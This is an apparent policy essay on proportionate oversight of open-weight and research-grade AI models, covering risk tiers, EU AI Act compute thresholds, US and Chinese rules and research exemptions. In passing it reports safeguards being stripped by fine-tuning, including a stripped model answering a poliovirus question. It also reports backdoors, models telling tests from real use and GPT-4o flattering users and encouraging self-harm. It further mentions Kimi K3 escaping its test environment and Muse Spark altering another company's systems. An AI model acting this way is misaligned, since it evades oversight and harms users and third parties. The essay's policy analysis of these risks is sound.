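# Proportionate oversight of open-weight and research-grade AI models

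## What open-weight and research-grade models are, and what a regulator cannot see or undo

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on a suitable computer without asking its developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have released models this way, as have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Universities, small laboratories and hobbyists publish many more.

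No one has a full list of the copies of these models or of the people running them, and no one can recall the copies, which makes the models hard for governments to oversee. Most of them pose little danger, but rules written for the few dangerous ones could impose heavy paperwork on everyone else. Proportionate oversight is the attempt to control the dangerous models without imposing that burden.

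### Weights, licences and derivatives

Open-weight models vary widely in size, and some can run on a phone or laptop. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (used here to mean weights), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, it needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory.

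People often call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that most AI developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. An outsider can then run, probe and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. Some developers add licence terms that forbid certain uses, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A regulator therefore has more reason to ask whether the weights have been released than what the licence terms are.

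A research-grade model is built or released for scientific study rather than as a product. The term is not a legal category, and because it describes only a model's purpose, it gives a regulator little information about what the model can do. BLOOM is a well-known example. BigScience, the research collaboration that built it, published its weights, data and code together, with some restrictions on use. Other research models are never shared outside the laboratory.

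Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to draft medical notes or to handle a minority language. The result is a derivative, and so is a model made by merging two others or compressing one. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and they can differ from the original in ways their makers did not intend. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. A test of the original model is therefore only partial evidence about the version a hospital or a bank runs.

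### One model's path from developer to deployer

A model can pass through many hands, as Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, shows. Moonshot, the developer, trained it and released the weights. Weights usually go next to a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face that stores them for download. Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count. A platform can count downloads, but anyone who downloads the weights can make any number of private copies.

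The next link was a modifier, Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to produce the derivative model Composer 2. Cursor had help from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through the provider Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor may not have needed a hosting platform. The last link is the deployer, which puts the model to use. Cursor filled this role too, by offering Composer 2 to programmers inside its product.

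When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. An outside developer found this out within hours by inspecting traffic from Cursor's software, which contained the base model's name in plain text, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor then confirmed it. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base.

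This was a mild case, because the company was prominent, it had a commercial arrangement, and Moonshot was happy with what happened. Even so, the public learned the model's origin only because someone curious noticed a label that happened to be visible. Someone who modified a model and wanted to hide its origin would presumably change the label.

More than one company can be between a model's developer and its user. Microsoft's cloud customers, for example, can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 through Fireworks on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The customer knows what the model is used for, Fireworks and Microsoft run it, and Moonshot need not know much about its use or how it is run.

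### What a developer can do with a hosted model

By contrast, the developer of a closed model offers it only as a service, so every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and block their accounts. It can also patch the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had been out for three days and that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.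 The government later relented, and access was due to resume on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

The order took effect, and the government could later reverse it, so if the shutdown was a mistake, it lasted less than three weeks. Kimi K3, whose performance Moonshot described as approaching Fable's, appeared later that July. A letter to Moonshot could stop the company's own service, but not the copies that other people had already downloaded.

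*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar flaw turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not make them.

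Closed developers also have limited control over their models. Tse and colleagues note that these companies see little of what their customers do with a model, and that customers can override safeguards through the fine-tuning services some companies sell. Still, when a model is hosted, a regulator can contact someone who can act on every authorised use of it.

### Why open weights are harder to oversee

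The first of six reasons Casper and colleagues give is that users can switch off safeguards that sit outside the model. Much of a hosted model's safety comes from separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends them as a protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as something that honest deployers can build into products.

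The safety training inside the model remains, but users can alter the model itself, which is the second reason. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They judge that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make this harder. Tse and colleagues explain that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model, which lets most people, who lack the skill to do this themselves, download the result.

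The third reason is that release is irreversible. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere or keep the one they have. Flaws also persist, because a company that built its product on a defective model keeps the defect until it chooses to update.

Fourth, no one monitors use centrally. But the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that many users will rent access from an inference provider, which can watch for abuse on its own machines. Use is hardest to monitor when people run smaller models on private computers, or when organisations can afford to run the largest models themselves. There are few such organisations, but they include some of the actors a security agency would worry about most.

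The fifth reason is the length of the supply chain. Several parties in different countries often modify and redistribute an open-weight model in turn, and any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes what the model does). It is then hard to decide who is responsible for the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats responsibility as an unsettled question when somebody has modified a model for harmful purposes.

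Finally, the spread of open-weight models is hard to track, which is a separate problem from monitoring their use. A regulator that cannot see what users type may still want to know where the copies are, which derivatives exist and how many people depend on them. Without that information, it can hardly weigh a model's harms against its benefits or tell where intervention would help. Researchers have methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, but these provide only partial information.

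### What a blanket restriction would cost

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries will never train one. Downloadable weights let them study and adapt an existing model. They would lose that option if a regulator responded to the list above by forbidding open release altogether.

The clearest benefit of open weights is independent scrutiny. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some research into how models work internally requires the weights, because a paid service does not expose enough. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Open weights also help with privacy, because an organisation can run the model on its own premises without sending sensitive data to anyone. Security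 teams can do the same when they look for weaknesses in their own systems. Open-weight models also add competition, since they are often cheaper and give customers an alternative to a handful of large suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this decentralising of power among the main benefits.

The evidence for these benefits is uneven. The research uses are easy to document, but Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects and had to infer them from open-source software and open science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues repeat that judgement but leave out the condition, which a regulator needs. One of the two organisations behind their framework releases open-weight models.

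A national ban would also leave many capable open-weight models in circulation. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of them are Chinese and would remain available if American developers stopped releasing theirs. The article is an opinion piece arguing for public funding of American models, but this point does not depend on that argument. Anthropic and Nvidia opposed blanket bans in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's opposition is more surprising than Nvidia's, because Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, while a ban would remove some of Anthropic's competitors.

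Doing nothing would still be risky. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### What "proportionate" asks, and when oversight can act

Proportionate oversight means that a regulator puts its effort where the danger is, and chooses the lighter of two measures when both would do the job. EU law also has a formal test for this. Oversight is disproportionate if it is too strict, as when a regulator demands an outside audit of a student's small translation model, or too lax, as when it allows a model that could help someone attack a power grid because the developer filled in the same short form as the student.

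The relevant danger is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the best closed models, and ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance for those well below that level. Models vary so much that some such sorting is unavoidable. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Legal thresholds are often based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but both compute and size are only rough guides to risk.

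Oversight is possible at three points, starting before release. At that point the developer still controls the weights and can test the model, delay it, offer it to a few vetted users first or keep it closed. Every option is still available, but the regulator has to judge the model by what strangers might later do with it.

After a model's weights are published, a regulator can still review the model periodically, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The published weights stay the same, but circumstances change as people build derivatives, connect the model to new tools or improve their defences. Each review requires work from both the regulator and the developer, even in years when there is nothing to find.

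The last opportunity for review is after an incident. An incident-triggered review opens only when a reported event meets a set condition, so a harmless model may never face one. But someone must first notice the event, identify the model involved and report it, and the Composer 2 episode suggests that identifying the model can be unreliable. Neither kind of review can recall the weights, but either can still change what hosting platforms, inference providers and known deployers do with their copies, and what the developer releases next.

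## Sorting models into risk tiers

A regulator that wants to review a few models closely and leave thousands alone has to decide which to review. The usual method is to sort models into risk tiers, where models that pose similar risk carry the same duties. Sorting mistakes are more serious for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a regulator puts a hosted model in too low a tier, it can later move the model up and order the developer to change it. It can also move an open-weight model up, but the developer can't change the copies other people already have.

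### Five criteria for a tier

Laws measure training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Measured capability is what the model can do in tests. Reach is how many people use or depend on the model, and intended use is what its developer built it for. Marginal risk is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is the hardest to measure.

| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses | How a regulator can check it |
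|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest and costliest models, even before release | Small models with dangerous skills; cheap modifications | Estimate it from the model's size and the developer's figure for training data |
| Measured capability | Dangerous skills in a model of any size | Skills that testers fail to bring out | Run tests or commission them, which is slow and costly |
| Reach | Ordinary flaws that affect many people | Dangerous models with few users; every model on its release day | Count downloads and ask large providers; private copies stay invisible |
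| Intended use | Models built for sensitive work, such as medicine | General models that people turn to other purposes | Read the developer's own documents |
| Marginal risk | Releases that let people do something new | A gradual build-up over many small steps | Compare the model with existing models and tools |

The main advantage of compute is that the developer knows it early, so a law can attach duties to a model before its release. A regulator can also check part of the figure by downloading the weights and counting them, though only the developer knows for certain how much data it trained the model on. But compute is only a loose measure of danger, because developers learn to get more out of the same compute, and a small model can gain skills with little compute by training on a larger model's answers.

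Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a capable outsider could get out of it with further training, which may be more than the released version shows. No regulator could assess every model on Hugging Face this way.

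A less obvious flaw of marginal risk is that it can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers release ten models, each slightly more capable than the last. Each adds little risk beyond the one before, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They also say that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, so the criterion is still more an aspiration than a working test.

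A practical regulator would probably use compute to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to assign each model a tier. It could also use reach to include a modest model that is built into thousands of products. Intended use is more helpful for setting a deployer's duties, because the same weights can be used to translate recipes or screen job applicants. It also matters for research exemptions.

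### The EU's two compute marks

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission, a model normally belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, since developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. It is also only a guide, so the class can include a versatile model trained with less compute or exclude a narrow one trained with more.

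The developer of such a model has up to five basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source release can remove both documentation duties and the need for a representative, but the copyright policy and the training summary remain.

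To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, license the model so that people can use, change and distribute it freely, and make no money from it. An open-weight model whose licence forbids certain uses would seem not to qualify. Two equally dangerous models, both free to download, could therefore face different paperwork requirements because of licence terms that hardly anyone can enforce.

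The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm across the whole EU market, for instance to public health or security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The extra duties end if the developer persuades the Commission that its model doesn't belong in this tier. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

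The open-source exemption doesn't apply in this tier. On top of the basic duties, the developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For open-weight models, the duty to prevent theft makes sense only until the weights are released. The Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines that explain these rules aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

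This design addresses the main weakness of compute by letting evidence about capability override it, moving a model to a higher or lower tier. For a small open-weight model, though, the override may come late, because someone must first notice that the model is unusually dangerous, and the people best placed to notice will often be those who have already downloaded it.

### A worked example, and what it means for derivatives

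Developers and regulators can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads during training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, so the download size can overstate the amount of computation.

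Take a model with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 69 times the EU's lower threshold but roughly 30 per cent short of the upper one, 10^25. With a suitable licence, the model would qualify for the open-source exemption. If its developer had trained it on about 52 trillion tokens instead, it would have reached the upper threshold and lost the exemption. A model's abilities barely change at that exact point, and a developer who wants to avoid the extra duties can stop just short of it.

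Now suppose a hospital fine-tunes this model on one billion tokens of medical text:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12,000 times what the hospital used. The hospital would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach it, and even then it would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

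Almost every derivative therefore falls outside these duties, as the Commission intended. It wanted people to be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. A regulator that required a file on every fine-tuned version would also soon receive more than it could review.

The rule does cover heavy retraining, and Composer 2 is a likely case. Cursor said that Moonshot's base model accounts for only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would then have a provider's duties for Composer 2 in the EU, whether or not anyone had noticed the Kimi label.

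But the rule misses the derivatives that matter most for misuse. Tse and colleagues report that very little further training can undo a model's safety training, and merging two models or compressing one may take no training at all. The compute used in a modification is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. People who strip safeguards on purpose would be unlikely to file documents under any rule, but many who weaken them by accident would presumably run a short test if a regulator asked.

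The same framework has a more sensible trigger, under which developers should retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, access to tools or form of release. A regulator couldn't enforce this on every hobbyist, but it could ask for retesting only from people who publish derivatives of systemic-risk models or whose derivatives have many users.

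### Thresholds in California and New York

American state laws set a higher compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU's upper threshold and over 14 times the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter model above. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally used different tests, but later amendments brought it into line with California's compute and revenue thresholds. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

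Neither law exempts open weights. Unlike the criteria in the table, the revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford the paperwork. That is a reasonable aim for proportionate oversight, but the test can give lighter duties to a small company with a very capable model, even though the harm from published weights doesn't depend on the publisher's income.

The state thresholds may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

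### China's treatment of open weights

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness" and also called for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims, though some observers took the first remark as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk.

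China has unusually well-developed rules for generative AI services hosted inside the country, especially on political censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has set basic safety requirements for these services since November 2025. Control over weights seems to be more discretionary. Webster argues that the government could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and so must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, since it already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests would be more likely to do so.

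In September 2025, TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the framework partly as a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Tse and colleagues note that TC260 has also recommended that developers and open-source communities set clearer rules on forbidden uses, security obligations and the disclosure of risks. A foreign developer can learn from this guidance what Chinese experts worry about, but would struggle to predict which releases Beijing would stop.

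### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is more specific about open weights. It is voluntary guidance for developers, and it applies only to models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier. It has no compute mark. Instead it asks developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people will run the model, and under what supervision. After an open release this could be almost anywhere.
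- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without its safeguards, including what a well-resourced outsider could add by further training.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

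The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. There is no formula, and Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement.

The framework explains well why a capability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one, since the weights reach every type of user at once and no one supervises those users. It is less helpful on resilience, because it refers only to "the receiving society" when published weights go to every society. A release that a country with strong cyber defences can absorb may be too much for a neighbour with weaker ones. A cautious developer would have to plan for the weaker country, but the framework leaves this out. A regulator would also find a holistic judgement hard to check, because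 two honest developers could reach opposite answers from the same facts.

The assessment places each model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies it maliciously. Its developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and feedback channels. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer releases the model in stages, gives vetted researchers access first, or keeps the model on its own servers while it assesses whether to publish. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, such as a set level of danger in cyber offence or biology, and the developer suspends the release.

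Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but it ends with weights anyone can download. A model that its developer means to publish can therefore stay in the yellow zone only temporarily. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can offer only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as hosting platforms.

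### Scrutiny scaled to the closed frontier

The framework also scales scrutiny to how capable a model is compared with the best closed models, on the reasoning that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Releases that exceed the best closed models get the heaviest testing and continuous monitoring, those at the same level get standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, and those well below get the lightest treatment. The main attraction for proportionate oversight is that this would spare most developers heavy scrutiny.

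How well this works depends on the size of the gap, which the UK AI Security Institute put at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in July 2026. Tse and colleagues don't say how far behind a model can be and still count as the same level, or how far behind it must be to count as well below it, so a developer whose model is four to seven months behind could argue for the lighter treatment.

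A larger problem is that the frontier moves. For example, closed models might first learn to break into well-defended company networks in January, with their developers keeping this ability behind filters and identity checks. If open-weight models lag by six months, one can do the same in July. Closed models have improved by then, so the open model is below the frontier and qualifies for less scrutiny. But its release lets anyone use the ability without those controls for the first time, which adds a great deal of risk because the controls had been working.

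Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the US government restricted them later that month. If one of them was then the best model for cyber work, and if the lag stayed the same, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early October 2026 and early January 2027. This projection is rough, but an official who agreed with the June order could hardly accept a simplified evaluation for the open-weight equivalent six months later.

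A single measure of how far a model is behind the frontier can also mislead. Moonshot described Kimi K3's performance as approaching Fable's, while Webster reports that a joint US and UK government analysis judged recent top Chinese models to be significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. Both can be true, since a model may be close to the frontier in general work and further behind in hacking. A regulator would need a separate estimate for each danger, and the UK institute's figure covers only cyber.

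The framework's red lines are a partial remedy because they apply however far behind a model is. A regulator could go further and tie heavy scrutiny to fixed levels of capability. Once a closed model had reached a dangerous level, every later open-weight model thought to be near that level would get the full set of tests, even if the capability was no longer new. The lag of four to seven months would still give enough notice to prepare a test and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, though probably not enough to repair all of those systems.

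### The US review that left open weights out

The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models". Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

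The government can have access to closed models for up to 30 days before release. During that time the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The tests of advanced cyber abilities are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Outsiders therefore know about the framework's scope only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

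Officials described the exclusion as provisional. At the August meeting, they said they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to people familiar with the meeting (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The text was still secret in September, so any change of scope is hard for outsiders to confirm (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

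One defence of the exclusion is that the framework depends on cooperation, and Chinese laboratories were never likely to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported another argument, that lighter rules may help smaller companies catch up with the leaders. But it also pointed out that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could choose to submit a model.

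Hoefer's point is fair for Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why American ones are exempt. MacCarthy (2026) uses Meta as his example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, publishing them would exempt the newer model from the review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something went wrong.

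MacCarthy blames a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they won more than they should have. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he would require any model sold in the American market, open or closed, to comply with US safety rules. He expects this to give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. That is speculative, since China might respond with conditions of its own, but the argument about Meta holds up without it.

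### Whether testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards

The most common objection to reviewing open-weight models is that regulators test them with their safeguards in place, while criminals can use versions without them. In some cases, someone can remove the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model's original safety training did not stop it from answering, though this doesn't show that the answer would have worked.

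MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or training new ones on their answers, and no one concludes that closed models need no safeguards. This reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can at least block the accounts used in such attempts.

MacCarthy's better argument concerns the risks of ordinary use, since much harm involves no attacker. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy admits that some of the most disturbing incidents of this kind involved closed models, and Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely. Even so, a company that installs an open-weight model unmodified will want to know whether it behaves safely, and testing that version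 can help answer the question.

To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, developers should test what a model can do after its safeguards are removed. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI calls for doing this before release, by modifying the model as a hostile expert would. If the modified model is no more dangerous than what people already have, the loss of its safeguards matters little. If it is much more dangerous, the developer can still keep the weights private. The objection therefore applies to tests that only check whether a model refuses bad requests, but not to tests of what the weights make possible.

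Tse and colleagues also warn that tests of how well safeguards survive tampering can overstate their durability, and they want developers to report the wider uncertainty that results. A test also achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. MacCarthy accepts this and would ban models that fail, though whether anyone could enforce such a ban is a separate question. A regulator should assign an open-weight model to a risk tier based on what it can do with its safeguards off, and use the results with safeguards on to advise the people who will run it unchanged.

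## Deciding when a research model is exempt

The EU's main research exemption depends on why a model was built, which a risk tier based on capability does not reflect. A model that qualifies is exempt from all duties under the AI Act, however capable it is. Regulators therefore need to know which models qualify and when they stop qualifying.

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in Recital 25, one of the Act's explanatory passages. They wanted to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The exemption is also practical, because a university group rarely has a compliance department and a model that stays on its own computers can harm few people. Most problems with research exemptions begin when the group publishes the weights, because the model's reach is then no longer limited.

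### What the laws exempt, and until when

Article 2(6) exempts an AI model or system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and brought it into use. A model stays exempt for as long as that is its only purpose. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development of any kind, including work on commercial products, but only "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company training a commercial chatbot can rely on Article 2(8) until launch, but it can't rely on Article 2(6).

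The exemption in Article 2(8) has two limits. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that developers of systemic-risk models must manage risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A hospital that runs a new model only for technical checks, unrelated to treatment, may still be in the development phase, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. It also describes ways a developer might try to stay exempt, such as running the system abroad or splitting a model across several systems. Real-world tests have their own rules, which a 2026 amendment to the Act extends to AI in more kinds of regulated product (Council of the EU, 2026).

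Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reads Article 2(6) narrowly. He takes "sole" to rule out a model with any second purpose, and says the developer must have built the model for science from the start. The Act separates scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither, so he borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. A model on a laboratory's own machines fits the scientific definition fairly well, but weights on a public hosting platform don't, because nobody controls the conditions in which people use them.

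Chemicals law is one possible guide, but Pistillo notes that other authors look to EU data protection law, which counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A company's laboratory could qualify far more easily under that definition.

Interoperable Europe, an official EU portal, reported that researchers and companies had asked for clarification by January 2026. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to prioritize guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research, medicines and medical devices. Guidance with that focus might still not settle what happens when a university publishes a model's weights.

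California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect academic research mainly through their compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, so a university with 1,000 of them would need almost eight years to reach the threshold. The $500 million revenue test protects universities less, because many large ones take in more than that every year.

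The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. On that wording, a university would lose the exemption for any work that wasn't academic research, such as selling access to a model. It would presumably keep the exemption if it published the model's weights with a paper.

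### A university posts weights with a paper

Lawyers disagree about whether a model keeps the EU's research exemption once it is published. Pistillo quotes Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023, before the AI Act's text was final, that a public release probably has purposes other than science and so ends the exemption. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's site, developers stay exempt if they primarily aim to release the model and its data as a scientific artifact, notably in academic and non-profit settings. But "primarily" is a looser test than the Act's "sole", and the guide's readers are people who want to publish models.

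The university is probably exempt from the duties on either view. A developer counts as a provider only if it supplies the model, whether paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product rules, authorities decide this case by case, based on the regularity of supply, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. A group that posts one model with one paper therefore seems exempt, while a university that publishes a new version every quarter and sells support for it does not.

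A university might choose a research-only licence to strengthen its claim that the model's sole purpose is science, but this licence disqualifies the model from the Act's separate open-source exemptions, which Osborne (2025) sets out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. If the university then failed to establish that purpose, it would have to complete more paperwork than if it had let everyone use the model.

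### A company builds a product on those weights

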